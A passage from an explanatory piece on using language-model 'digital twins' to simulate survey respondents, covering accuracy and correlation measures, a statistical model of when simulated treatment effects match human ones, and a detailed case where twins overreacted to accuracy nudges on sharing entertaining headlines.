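Twins given five demographic facts did barely better than guessing the most common answer. Twins given the interview closed nearly half of the gap between that guess and people's consistency in their own answers, and twins given both the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds. In the mega-study, the full profile closed only about 3 percent of the corresponding gap. Park and colleagues' twins therefore did better, even allowing for the easier questions. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, but they had collected the data and done the first analyses before then.

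Interview twins were about nine points more accurate than twins with only demographics, whether the model was GPT-4o or the newer Opus 5.5. The newer model raised the accuracy of both kinds of twin by about four points.

### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues also reported correlations far above the mega-study's 0.2, because they computed a different kind of correlation. For each person, they correlated her five scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with her twin's five scores, then averaged over people. They did the same with five economic games. This is a correlation within each person, across questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlate across people on one question.

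The correlation within each person can be high even when all the twins give the same answers. If most people give away a larger share of the money in one game than in another, a model that returned the average person's choices for all 1,052 participants would predict quite well how each person's choices vary between games. But it could not distinguish generous people from selfish ones.

The 2026 revision gives both kinds, so readers can see how much the choice matters. Park and colleagues' figures are for interview twins.

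| Twins and questions | Across people | Within each person |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 164 outcomes | 0.20 | – |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, German panel, best setup | 0.59 | – |
| Park and colleagues, Big Five traits | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| *The same people, two weeks later* | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Park and colleagues, economic games | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| *The same people, two weeks later* | 0.44 | 0.90 |

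In the games, twins given only demographics did better than the interview twins within each person (0.56 to 0.48), but the interview twins did better across people (0.11 to 0.04).

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports correlations both across people and within a person for twins from the Twin-2K-500 panel, on the 17 tasks that the participants took twice. It calls the first "item-level" and the second "participant-profile." It computes both from ranks instead of raw answers and compares them with a chance baseline of 1,000 rounds of random answers.

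Kinzinger and Hartmann, working with a German panel, measure correlation across people, as the mega-study does. Their best setup reached 0.59, about three times the mega-study's correlation. With Qwen 3 as the base model, accuracy was 0.65 to 0.66 with an empty profile, and the full record added 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 in the mega-study.

Much of the difference probably arises because the held-out questions come from the same survey as the profile. Only about 4 percent of those questions concern attitudes, values and personality, while 22 percent concern migration and integration and 16 percent housing and the household. The result may be encouraging for a company that wants to fill gaps in its customer records, but it is weaker evidence about how a person will react to something new.

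Their grid of setups also contains a real case in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. When Gemma 4, with reasoning on, received the last quarter of the record, its accuracy rose from 0.772 to 0.788, but its correlation across people fell from 0.542 to 0.502.

Pollsters mostly need neither kind of correlation, since they want to know what share of a population holds a view. In a September 2026 study of synthetic surveys, the Pew Research Center's answer to whether AI can stand in for human survey-takers was "Not really."

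### Whether richer records remove the distortions

Since the mega-study, Park and colleagues have checked their own data for the same distortions. Twins given only demographics showed them clearly. On the General Social Survey, these twins agreed with a simulation given no personal information 75 percent of the time, and with their own person 61 percent of the time. Twins given the interview and the survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time, and with their own person 73 percent of the time. In a separate test, these twins also agreed with their person 3.6 points more often than with a prediction from demographics.

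The group measures improved too. The spread of the twins' answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of that of the people's answers. The distance between averages fell from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16, which by the earlier arithmetic is like going from a sample of about ten people to one of about forty. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology is 0.26 among participants, but it was 0.57 in the demographics-only twins. It fell to 0.38 with the richer record, so the twins' attitudes still followed ideology more closely than people's did. The gap in accuracy between ideological groups shrank to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency.

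This result is much better than the mega-study's, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the interviews, because the base model was also newer and the questions were closer to the record. Running Peng and colleagues' 19 studies with interview transcripts in the prompt would settle this, but that can't be done with the existing data because the two projects recruited different people.

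The improvement did not extend to the economic games, which participants played for real money. In one game, they received $5 and decided how much to pass to another participant. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28 of the scale. The twins were off by 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information they had, while people who repeated the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Richer records also left the twins' choices just as close to those of a rational player maximizing earnings, a distortion that Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality.

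The interviews may not contain the information needed to predict how people play the games. No one said in their interview how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found grounds for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. People can talk for two hours about their lives and values without revealing what they do when they have to give something up. Responding to an opt-out form is a choice rather than an opinion, so the games may be the better guide to how well Ruth's twin would predict what she does with the form.

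## What it means for an intervention to work the same way on twins

To find out what an opt-out form does, an agency needs the difference between two answers, and a score for single answers doesn't measure that. Write $\hat Y_i(1)$ for the answer person $i$'s twin would give with the intervention and $\hat Y_i(0)$ for its answer without. The average effect on the twins is

$$\tau_{\text{twin}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat Y_i(1) - \hat Y_i(0)\right].$$

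Premise 2 is that $\tau_{\text{twin}}$ equals $\tau$, the average effect on the people themselves.

Premise 2 can hold even when the twins carry no information about individuals. Suppose a panel of twins reproduces every person's answer perfectly, and a researcher then shuffles the twins' answers at random within each condition, so that Ruth's twin ends up with someone else's answer. Each condition's average stays the same, and so does the effect, but nobody can use the twins to tell who gave which answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses this thought experiment to separate matching a population from predicting its members.

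### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Patryk Perkowski of Yeshiva University, a co-author of the mega-study, worked out in 2025 when an experiment on twins gives the right effect for people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, summarize his model. It treats a twin's answer as the person's answer plus three errors:

$$\hat Y_i(Z) = Y_i(Z) + \eta_i + \beta_Z + \xi_i(Z).$$

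$Z$ is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The personal error $\eta_i$ is the same in both conditions. For example, Ruth's twin might be 20 points too generous with either form because her record leaves out what makes her cautious. The condition error $\beta_Z$ is the same for all twins in a given condition, as when the wording of the opt-out form makes every twin 5 points too willing. The noise $\xi_i(Z)$ averages to zero.

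Subtracting the twin's answer without the intervention from its answer with it gives

$$\hat Y_i(1) - \hat Y_i(0) = \left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right] + (\beta_1 - \beta_0) + \left[\xi_i(1) - \xi_i(0)\right].$$

The personal error was in both answers, so it has dropped out. Averaging over many people removes the noise as well and leaves

$$\tau_{\text{twin}} = \tau + (\beta_1 - \beta_0).$$

The twins therefore give the right effect if $\beta_1 = \beta_0$, which Perkowski calls the Treatment-Invariant Simulation Assumption. The condition errors can be any size, provided they are equal.

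In the mega-study's organ donation experiment, each twin got only one of the two forms, so Ruth's personal error could not be canceled by comparing her twin's answers to both. Random assignment instead makes the personal errors about equal on average in the two groups, so they roughly cancel when the groups are compared. They don't cancel if the agency already knows how many people register with its current form, simulates only the new one, and compares the twins' answers with the real registrations. The result is then $\tau$ plus $\beta_1$ plus the average personal error.

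Perkowski also considers a version in which the personal and condition errors multiply, so that the twin's answer is $Y_i(Z) + \eta_i\beta_Z + \xi_i(Z)$. Here $\eta_i$ describes how strongly, and in which direction, a particular twin reacts to the cues in a prompt. The estimate is off by the average of $\eta_i(\beta_1 - \beta_0)$. Hullman and colleagues require this average to be zero in addition to requiring equal condition errors, but in the equation as they print it, equal condition errors already make it zero. The average is also zero if twins that overreact balance twins that underreact. The overall estimate is then right, but estimates within groups can still be wrong, for example if conservatives' twins overreact and liberals' twins underreact.

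### Two invented panels

Suppose four people rate how likely they are to register as donors, from 0 to 100. With the opt-in form they answer 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the opt-out form adds 10 points to each answer. Their twins have personal errors of +40, −20, +30 and +30, and no condition errors. The twins therefore answer 60, 10, 70 and 80 with the opt-in form and 70, 20, 80 and 90 with the opt-out form.

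Now suppose the opt-out form adds only 6 points, so the people answer 26, 36, 46 and 56. Their new twins answer 23, 33, 43 and 53 with either form.

| | Average, opt-in | Average, opt-out | Effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 10-point nudge | 35 | 45 | +10 | – |
| Their inaccurate twins | 55 | 65 | +10 | 0.70 |
| People, 6-point nudge | 35 | 41 | +6 | – |
| Their accurate twins | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0.97 |

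The twins in the last row are never more than 3 points off, and they rank the four people correctly under both forms. But they don't respond to the nudge at all, because their condition errors are +3 and −3, and that 6-point difference exactly cancels the effect.

Nudges usually move answers by a small part of the scale, so twins that don't respond to a nudge lose very little accuracy. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90 percent of cases correctly. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

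Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, bounds the error in the average effect estimated from twins. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, at any cut-off on the scale and in either condition, between the share of people and the share of twins who answer at or below that cut-off. The estimated effect can then be wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$ times the range of the scale. Even twins with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, which would be unusually good, could completely miss a 10-point effect on a 100-point scale, or double it.

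### What the model fills in

The condition errors are plausibly equal, because the twin has the same base model, record and instructions in both conditions, and only a few words of the prompt change. But those few words can change much more than the researcher intended.

If a researcher shows a real shopper a carton of milk for $2 instead of $4, the price she paid last week stays the same. When a language model simulates the shopper, it has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, such as what she paid last week, and it may fill it in differently at $2 than at $4.

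Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with 40 products from Walmart, mostly groceries. They varied each price from zero to twice the regular price in 11 steps and asked gpt-4o-mini, playing the customer, what it had paid for the product last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price it gave. It also gave higher prices for a competing product and more days until the product expired. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, where yogurt is often cheap because it is about to go off, but they invalidate an experiment meant to change only the price.

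Gui and Toubia then had the model decide whether to buy, 50 times for each product and price, and asked about 1,000 Americans the same question with random prices. Respondents chose to buy less often as the price rose. The simulated customers were more likely to buy at mid-range prices than at low or high ones, even with the price of zero left out. According to the simulation, a shop with low prices could sell more by raising them.

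Those customers were generic, whereas a twin's record fixes many things about the person. But adding demographic details improved Gui and Toubia's results without removing the problem. They also used the Twin-2K-500 panel, which had taken the same pricing study, to increase the number of personal characteristics in the prompt in stages from 14 to 30. The error fell at first and then rose again. A personal record also doesn't describe the shop. When Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product to the prompt for Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought the Coke when it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. Mentioning a fact to hold it constant also made the model give it too much weight.

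The same could happen with a donor form. Opt-out forms are common in countries where most people are donors, so the opt-out wording might lead the model to assume a society where donating is normal. Ruth's record places her in the Midwest, which helps, but Ruth also knows what her friends have done and what she has told her family, whichever form she gets, and her record doesn't contain these things.

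Gui and Toubia argue that better models won't solve this, because the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at $4" could be a question about what customers do when a researcher sets the price to $4, or about what they do when they come across that price in ordinary life. The two questions have different correct answers, so a model given the same prompt for both will get at least one of them wrong.

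Their remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random, what range it comes from, and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error for every model they tried, by 1 to more than 60 percent. For gpt-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Fine-tuning on the survey answers for other kinds of product brought it down to 0.134, or to 0.113 when they also described the experiment in both training and testing.

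Some of the gain from describing the experiment may come from a change of role, since the ordinary prompt told the model that it was a customer and the new one told it that it was an expert in predicting customer behavior. Telling a twin about the other form also puts it in a different position from the person it copies, who did not know about it. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, mention the related danger that a model told about the design will react to features of the experiment itself.

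As an easy check, Laudy suggests giving twins two versions of something that people are known to answer alike. If the twins' answers differ between versions, so do their errors. Accuracy with the current form is weak evidence of accuracy with a new one, and Laudy adds a penalty for moving between them. The penalty should be small if the two conditions are similar and there are some human answers for both. For a nudge that nobody has seen, there are no human answers under the new condition.

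Persson and colleagues at Spotify point out that a test on people is correct by design, while a test on a language model is "correct only by assumption." They add that the assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would save the most.

### Four standards of match

No panel of twins will match a human effect exactly, and few decisions need it to. In a hypothetical example, an agency has three draft letters, and we can compare the true effect of each, in percentage points, with the effects that three different panels of twins would show.

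| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| Twins that triple every effect | −3 | +6 | +15 |
| Twins that add 3 points to every effect | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| Twins that mix up B and C | −1 | +5 | +2 |

One standard is that an intervention's effect has the **same sign** on twins as on respondents. The agency could use twins that meet this standard to decide to drop letter A. The sign would be enough if the agency had only one letter and sending it cost nothing. The twins that mix up B and C also meet this standard, but the agency would still pick the wrong letter if it relied on them.

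When twins are used to choose which ideas to test on people, they should give the **same ranking** of those ideas as people would. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from technology companies and universities, argues that a model used for screening need not estimate effects precisely as long as it reliably separates promising ideas from the rest. It also proposes testing a random sample of the rejected ideas on people, which would catch some of the nudges that work on people but had no effect on the twins.

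In Perkowski's equation, ranking the letters looks easier than getting the sign of their effects right. Each letter's estimated effect is off by the error in that letter's condition minus the error in the control condition. The control error is the same for all three letters, so it shifts their estimated effects equally and doesn't change their order. A control error of −3 alone would produce the twins that add 3 points to every effect. These twins identify the best letter, but they would also lead an agency to send letter A when it would do better to send nothing.

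**Same size.** An agency needs to know the size of an effect when the intervention costs money. If a letter pays for itself only when it raises registrations by 3 points, the twins that triple every effect will make letter B look profitable when it loses money. Chou and colleagues likewise want a model used for launch decisions to estimate the size of the benefits and harms. Hewitt and colleagues, whose work Gui and Toubia cite, found that GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects but were too large. In Persson and colleagues' data on headlines, the raw model answers recovered only 39 percent of the human effect. If the twins were always off by the same factor, a researcher could divide by it, but she would need human results to learn what it is.

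**The effect varies between people in the same way.** An average effect of 2 points could mean 2 points for everybody, or 10 points for one person in five and nothing for the rest. An agency that wants to send the letter only to people it will work on has to know which of these is true. The correlation across people shows only whether twins put people's answers in the right order, but targeting depends on the order of their effects. The accurate twins in the earlier example ordered the answers perfectly but showed no effect for anyone.

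### Testing whether two effects differ

An effect can be statistically significant (larger than chance would usually produce) in people but not in twins even when the two effects don't differ significantly. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the twins failed. Suppose the nudge moves people by 6 points with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 2.5, and twins by 3 points with a standard error of 2. The effect is significant in people ($p = 0.02$) but not in twins ($p = 0.13$). Yet the difference between the two effects is 3 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2^2}$, or about 3.2, so it could easily be chance ($p = 0.35$).

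It is also a mistake to conclude that an intervention works the same way on people and twins because both effects are significant. Both can be significant when people move by 4 points and twins by 16. Significance in twins means little by itself, because a researcher can add twins until almost any effect is significant.

The right test is for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. The researcher puts the people's and the twins' answers in one dataset and fits

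$$Y = a + bT + cS + d\,(T \times S) + \text{error},$$

where $T$ is 1 for answers given with the intervention and $S$ is 1 for answers from twins. Then $b$ is the effect on people and $b + d$ is the effect on twins, so $d$ is the difference between them. In Perkowski's model $d$ estimates $\beta_1 - \beta_0$, and testing whether $d$ is zero is a test of premise 2. Because each twin copies one person in the dataset, the standard errors have to allow for the two answers being related.

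A non-significant $d$ doesn't show that the effects are equal. In the example with 6 and 3 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +9. That range includes 0, which would mean the effects are equal, and 6, which would mean the twins did not respond. A more informative approach is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and see whether the interval excludes differences that large.

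Suppose an intervention's effect on twins differs from its effect on people by half the human effect. Detecting that difference as reliably as the original study could detect the human effect takes about eight times as many people as the original study, and an equal number of twins. Halving the size of the effect to be detected quadruples the required sample, and comparing two estimates instead of one doubles it again. Hullman and colleagues cite a better-known figure from the statistician Andrew Gelman, 16 times, which applies when a researcher splits one sample into two groups and compares the effects in them.

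### Running one twin through both conditions

The discussion so far applies whether each twin takes one form or both. Running a twin through both forms cancels its personal error exactly and gives a simulated effect for each person, which a company could use to decide who gets which message.

When a model samples its answers, part of each simulated effect is noise, because two requests for the same twin can differ even with an identical prompt. Laudy's framework avoids this by using the same random draw for both conditions, which two separate requests to a commercial model don't do. Averaging many answers per condition reduces the noise. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* avoids sampling by reading off the probability GPT-5.4 gives each option, but the average effects estimated from twins alone were still badly biased.

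A deeper difficulty would remain even with a noiseless twin. An experiment that shows each person only one form cannot determine how many people would have responded differently to the other. In the donor experiment, 42 percent register with the opt-in form and 60 percent with the opt-out form. The opt-out form may have turned 18 percent of people into donors and put nobody off. It may instead have turned 23 percent into donors, while 5 percent resented the presumption and unticked the box. At the extreme, 58 percent could have switched to donating and 40 percent away from it. All three possibilities produce the same registration rates.

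Two panels of twins could therefore both match people perfectly in each condition and still differ completely in whom the form affected. Laudy separates quantities that depend only on the answers within each condition, such as the average effect, from those that depend on how each person's answers in the two conditions are related. Researchers can test the first kind against human data, but they can only work out limits for the second, such as the 18 to 58 percent here. For many nudges, even a within-subject experiment on people can't determine the second kind.

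A researcher can check the twins' individual effects indirectly by sorting participants according to those effects, for example into a half with large simulated effects and a half with small ones, and computing the real effect in each half from the randomized experiment. If the simulated effects help predict who responds, the real effect should be larger in the first half. This is another interaction test, so it also needs a large sample. A good result would justify sending the letter to the first half, but it would not show that Ruth's twin was right about her.

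## The accuracy nudge: a case where twins responded and people did not

People share false news stories they could have recognized as false if they had thought about it. An accuracy nudge tries to get them to think about accuracy just before they decide what to share, for example by asking whether an unrelated headline is true. It is cheap, and nobody has to decide in advance which stories are false. One of the mega-study's 19 experiments tested two accuracy nudges on people and their twins. The twins became better at sharing true headlines rather than false ones, but the people did not.

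### The original experiment

Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues published the best-known evidence for accuracy nudges in *Nature* in 2021. In their study 5, 1,286 Americans saw true and false political headlines and rated how likely they would be to share each one. A control group went straight to the headlines. A second group first rated the accuracy of a nonpolitical headline, and a third first answered a question about how important it is to share only accurate content. A fourth group, the "active control," first rated how funny a headline was, to check that any change came from thinking about accuracy and not simply from doing a warm-up task.

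The outcome was truth discernment, the willingness to share true headlines minus the willingness to share false ones. If the outcome counted only false headlines, a nudge that made people share less of everything would look like a success. Both accuracy nudges raised discernment, but rating funniness did not.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, explain the effect with a model of limited attention. The value a person expects to get from sharing a post $x$ is

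$$U(x) = -a_1\beta_F F(x) + \sum_{i=2}^{k} a_i\beta_i C_i(x).$$

$F(x)$ is how false the post is, and each $C_i(x)$ is some other feature, such as humor or political slant. The $\beta$ terms are fixed and measure how much the person cares about each feature. Each $a$ is 1 if she is currently paying attention to the corresponding feature and 0 otherwise, and she can attend to only a few features at a time. The nudge makes it more likely that $a_1$ is 1. Pennycook and Rand's group fitted the model to data and found that the average participant disliked sharing falsehoods at least as much as she liked sharing politically agreeable news, but often wasn't thinking about whether the news was false.

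According to the model, a nudge will do nothing for someone who is already thinking about accuracy. It will also do little for someone who cares more about another feature, or who can't tell that the headline is false.

### The same nudges with entertaining headlines

Peng and colleagues followed the design of study 5 with 1,003 people and their twins, about 250 in each of the four conditions. They replaced the political headlines with entertaining ones, since people may share a funny story without caring much whether it is true. Eight of the 16 headlines were true, such as "Spotify Launches Playlists For Dogs Left Home Alone," and eight were false, such as one about the discovery of pink bananas. Participants rated how likely they were to share each headline from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely).

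The regression coefficients in the supplement give these average ratings:

| Task before the headlines | People, false | People, true | Twins, false | Twins, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.82 | 2.79 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Rate how funny a headline is | 2.95 | 2.78 | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| Rate how accurate a headline is | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 3.39 |
| Say whether sharing accurate content is important | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 3.04 |

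In the control condition, neither people nor twins were more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Rating a headline's accuracy lowered the twins' willingness to share false headlines by 0.35 points and raised their willingness to share true ones by 0.27, so their discernment rose by 0.61 (the changes don't add up exactly because of rounding). In people, the same task lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.04 points and raised it for true ones by 0.01, so discernment rose by 0.05. The importance question raised discernment by 0.44 points in twins and 0.03 in people.

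The table also shows that people did respond to the importance question. They became about 0.3 points less willing to share anything, true or false, which is the case that truth discernment is meant to catch. (One regression table in the supplement gives the coefficient for false headlines as +0.32, but two others give −0.32 and agree with the first on every other shared coefficient, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint.)

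Peng and colleagues tested whether the nudges worked differently on twins and people with an interaction test like the one described for premise 2. This one has a third factor, whether the headline is true, because the outcome is itself a difference between true and false headlines. The accuracy rating raised discernment by 0.57 points more in twins than in people (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.85), and the importance question raised it by 0.41 points more (0.12 to 0.69). The overall three-way interaction was significant ($p < .001$) and remained so when they allowed people to differ in how much they responded, and when they analyzed the 16 headlines separately instead of averaging them.

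They also repeated the original paper's analysis, which turns each rating into "likely" or "unlikely" to share and drops anyone who would never share such content. The accuracy rating widened the gap between the percentages of true and false headlines that twins were likely to share by 14 percentage points, and the importance question widened it by 12. For people, each widened the gap by 1 point, which chance could easily explain.

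### Why the twins responded

Peng and colleagues suggest that people share entertaining stories because they enjoy them, while a language model has no such enjoyment. In terms of the attention model, the nudge may well have made people think about accuracy, but they cared more about a good story. Peng and colleagues describe the twins as "idealized rational agents" who behave as people would if their only goal were to share accurate information.

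This explanation may be right about the people, but it doesn't fit the twins very well. If the twins had been responding only on the basis of accuracy, they would have favored the true headlines in the control condition too, but their discernment there was −0.02. They distinguished true headlines from false ones only when accuracy had come up earlier in the survey.

Another of the 19 experiments, sub-study 11, shows what twins respond to when nobody has brought up accuracy. 300 people and their twins each rated 18 news articles on how likely they would be to share them, from 1 to 7. Peng and colleagues varied five features of the articles and estimated for each respondent how far the rating moved between the best and the worst version of each feature:

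| Feature | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Headline (four versions) | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| Source (Reddit, Quora, BBC News or PBS News) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Number of likes (20, 200 or 2,000) | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Political lean | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Entertaining or informative content | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The headline had the largest effect on both people's and twins' ratings, although the effect was smaller for twins. People rated the two more entertaining headlines an average of 0.74 points higher than the two less entertaining ones, and twins rated them 0.60 points higher. Twins preferred the more entertaining headlines more consistently, in 80 percent of comparisons, versus 55 percent for people. Since twins do respond to entertainment, indifference to it can't be the main reason the nudges worked on them.

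A second possibility is that twins give the socially approved answer, as they tend to do elsewhere in the mega-study. Sub-study 11 supports this for what twins say matters to them, but not for how they rate articles. When asked directly, twins rated an article's source as more important to them than people did (5.97 against 5.19 out of 7) and put the number of likes last of the five features. But the number of likes affected their ratings of articles almost as much as the headline did, and 99 percent of twins preferred 2,000 likes to 20.

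Approval also doesn't explain why twins responded more to rating a headline's accuracy (0.61) than to the importance question (0.44). Unlike the rating task, the importance question asks for an opinion about good conduct and has an obvious right answer. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence for approval.

The way twins take a survey may help explain their response. All four conditions included the importance question, which the control group answered after rating the headlines and the importance group answered before. Since a twin gets the whole survey at once, the importance nudge only changed where the question appeared in its prompt. But a model writes its answers in order, so a twin in the importance condition had already written that accuracy is important before rating the headlines, and it may have kept its later answers consistent with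 that one. People also like to be consistent, but apparently not enough to change which of these headlines they would share.

#### Repeating the published finding

Peng and colleagues point out that the twins responded as earlier research would predict. The *Nature* paper and many follow-ups appeared well before the base model's training ended, so the model may have learned that accuracy nudges raise discernment and applied this when answering as the twins. The twins also reproduced the smaller finding that rating funniness makes no significant difference to discernment.

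But the twins' effect of 0.61 points on the six-point scale was more than three times the published one. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, combined all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Asking people to rate a single headline raised discernment by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.17 points on the six-point scale. The published effect also came almost entirely from people sharing fewer false headlines, with no significant change for true ones, whereas nearly half of the twins' gain after the accuracy rating came from greater willingness to share true headlines. These differences don't rule out leakage, because a model that had learned the direction of the effect but not its size could still produce these numbers.

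#### Following the source names

The design of the experiment allows a simpler explanation. Every true headline appeared with a trusted source (The Wall Street Journal, The Economist, PBS News or BBC News), and every false headline appeared with an untrusted one (The Funny Times, Quora, The National Enquirer or Reddit). At the end of the survey, respondents rated the trusted sources 72 percent trustworthy on average and the untrusted ones 28 percent. A respondent could therefore sort all the headlines correctly by source alone.

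Reliance on the source name fits the twins' behavior better than the other explanations do, though not perfectly. Once a prompt has brought up accuracy, the source name is the most obvious clue to it. A twin that relied on the name would become more willing to share the true headlines and less willing to share the false ones, as happened after the accuracy rating. After the importance question, however, twins' ratings of true headlines fell slightly. The twins could also have used two other clues. Almost all the false headlines are about discoveries in science and nature, while most of the true ones are odd stories about people. The true ones were also based on real news, some of which the base model may have seen in training.

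Peng and colleagues conclude from sub-study 11 that twins were sensitive to how trustworthy a source is and people were not, but the results only partly support this. Twins favored the trusted source in 69 percent of comparisons and people in only 46 percent, but the average advantage of a trusted source was almost the same, 0.20 points for twins and 0.19 for people. Many people would never share such articles, and giving them all the same low rating counts as not favoring the trusted source, which may explain part of the gap in percentages. Twins seem to have applied a small preference for trusted sources uniformly, while people differed from one another.

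Even so, sub-study 11 contained no accuracy nudge, so it can't show whether a nudge makes twins rely more on the source. Researchers could find out by rerunning the original experiment on twins alone, with the source names swapped on half of the headlines. If the twins' gain in discernment followed the names and not the truth of the headlines, that would confirm the explanation.

### Later evidence on people

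The mega-study doesn't rule out that the nudge works on people. The accuracy rating raised their discernment by 0.05 points, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.25. The usual effect of 0.17 is well inside that interval, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed it. The twins' interval, from 0.41 to 0.82, doesn't overlap with the people's. Even if accuracy nudges work as well on entertaining headlines as on political ones, the effect on the twins was more than three times too large.

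Other research groups have mostly found the same small benefit. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated an earlier experiment on COVID-19 headlines and found no significant effect in the first 701 participants ($p = .67$), but a small significant one after raising the total to 1,583 ($p = .017$). *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a reminder about accuracy modestly improved discernment, while making people feel warmer toward the other party did not.

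Researchers disagreed about whether the nudges work on Republicans. The two sides eventually ran a joint analysis of 21 studies with 27,828 participants, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. In all 70 versions of the analysis, the nudges improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives. Depending on the version, they reduced sharing of false headlines by 3.3 to 14.6 percent among Republicans and by 7.6 to 19.1 percent among Democrats.

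Accuracy nudges have also reduced misinformation sharing outside the United States and on social media itself. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports that they reduced it by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9 percent, in an experiment on Facebook Messenger. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, tested reminders on 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, a reminder lowered the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6 percent.

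Hardly any of this evidence is about entertainment. All 20 experiments in Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis used political or COVID-19 headlines. In the 15 experiments with separate ratings of how accurate each headline seemed to people, the nudge reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least accurate, with a correlation of 0.77 between a headline's apparent accuracy and the nudge's effect on it. This suggests that the nudge might not work on some false headlines because people who believe them have no reason to stop sharing them when reminded of accuracy.

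That may be what happened with the bees that glow in the dark. Pennycook and Rand recommend including a separate group that only rates how believable the headlines are. The mega-study's experiment had no such group, so we can't distinguish people who knew a story was false and shared it for fun from people who believed it. But accuracy nudges usually have a larger effect when people start with poor discernment, and people here started with none, so by that standard they had plenty of room to improve.

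### What the twins would have told a policymaker

Suppose a social media company wants to reduce the sharing of false entertainment news and tests both nudges on twins. In the test, both nudges work, and asking users to rate a headline works better because the twins then share more true stories as well as fewer false ones. A careful analyst would compare this with the published research and find the same nudges, the same direction of effect and the same null result for rating funniness. This agreement would make the company more confident in the twins, although their answers may have come partly from that same research.

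A test on people would have shown no clear gain from either nudge. It would also have shown that the importance question made people about 0.3 points less willing to share true stories, compared with 0.08 points for twins. That drop would matter to news publishers that depend on the platform for readers.

Acting on the twins' result would probably do little direct harm, and the nudge is cheap. The greater risk is that the company might stop looking for something more effective. Peng and colleagues suggest that entertaining content may need a stronger intervention, such as rewarding people for sharing accurate stories, and a company that believed it had already gained 14 percentage points would have little reason to try one.

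## Defaults, decoys, primes and other interventions

The accuracy nudge changed what twins shared but had little effect on what people shared. In seven more of the mega-study's experiments, twins underreacted about as often as they overreacted, and sometimes they moved in the opposite direction from people. Researchers therefore can't correct for the error just by discounting the effects they see in twins.

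### Two defaults

Peng and colleagues ran their default study on 600 people and their twins. They took the organ donation question word for word from a classic experiment. In the energy question, the opt-in version gave people the cheaper, conventional supplier unless they switched, and the opt-out version gave them the green one.

The default on the organ donation form had little effect on people. About 57 percent were donors with the opt-in form and 61 percent with the opt-out form, compared with about 54 and 88 percent of twins. For green energy, by contrast, the opt-out version raised people's take-up of the green supplier by 25 percentage points and twins' take-up by at most 7 points.

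Peng and colleagues measured these effects with a logistic regression, coding the opt-out form as 1 and the opt-in form as −1. Each coefficient is therefore half the difference in log-odds between the two forms, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of people who choose an option to people who don't. For organ donation, the coefficients are 0.09 in people and 0.92 in twins. For green energy, they are 0.50 in people ($p < .001$) and 0.14 in twins ($p = .08$).

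For green energy, only the effect on people is significant, so the difference between the two effects needs a test of its own. A rough one is easy to do, since both coefficients have a standard error of 0.08:

$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.14}{\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.08^2}} \approx 3.2.$$

A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 times, so the default affected twins less than people. The test is probably slightly conservative, because it ignores the correlation between each person's answer and their twin's. The default may still have affected twins, since the confidence interval for its effect on them includes everything from no effect to about 15 points.

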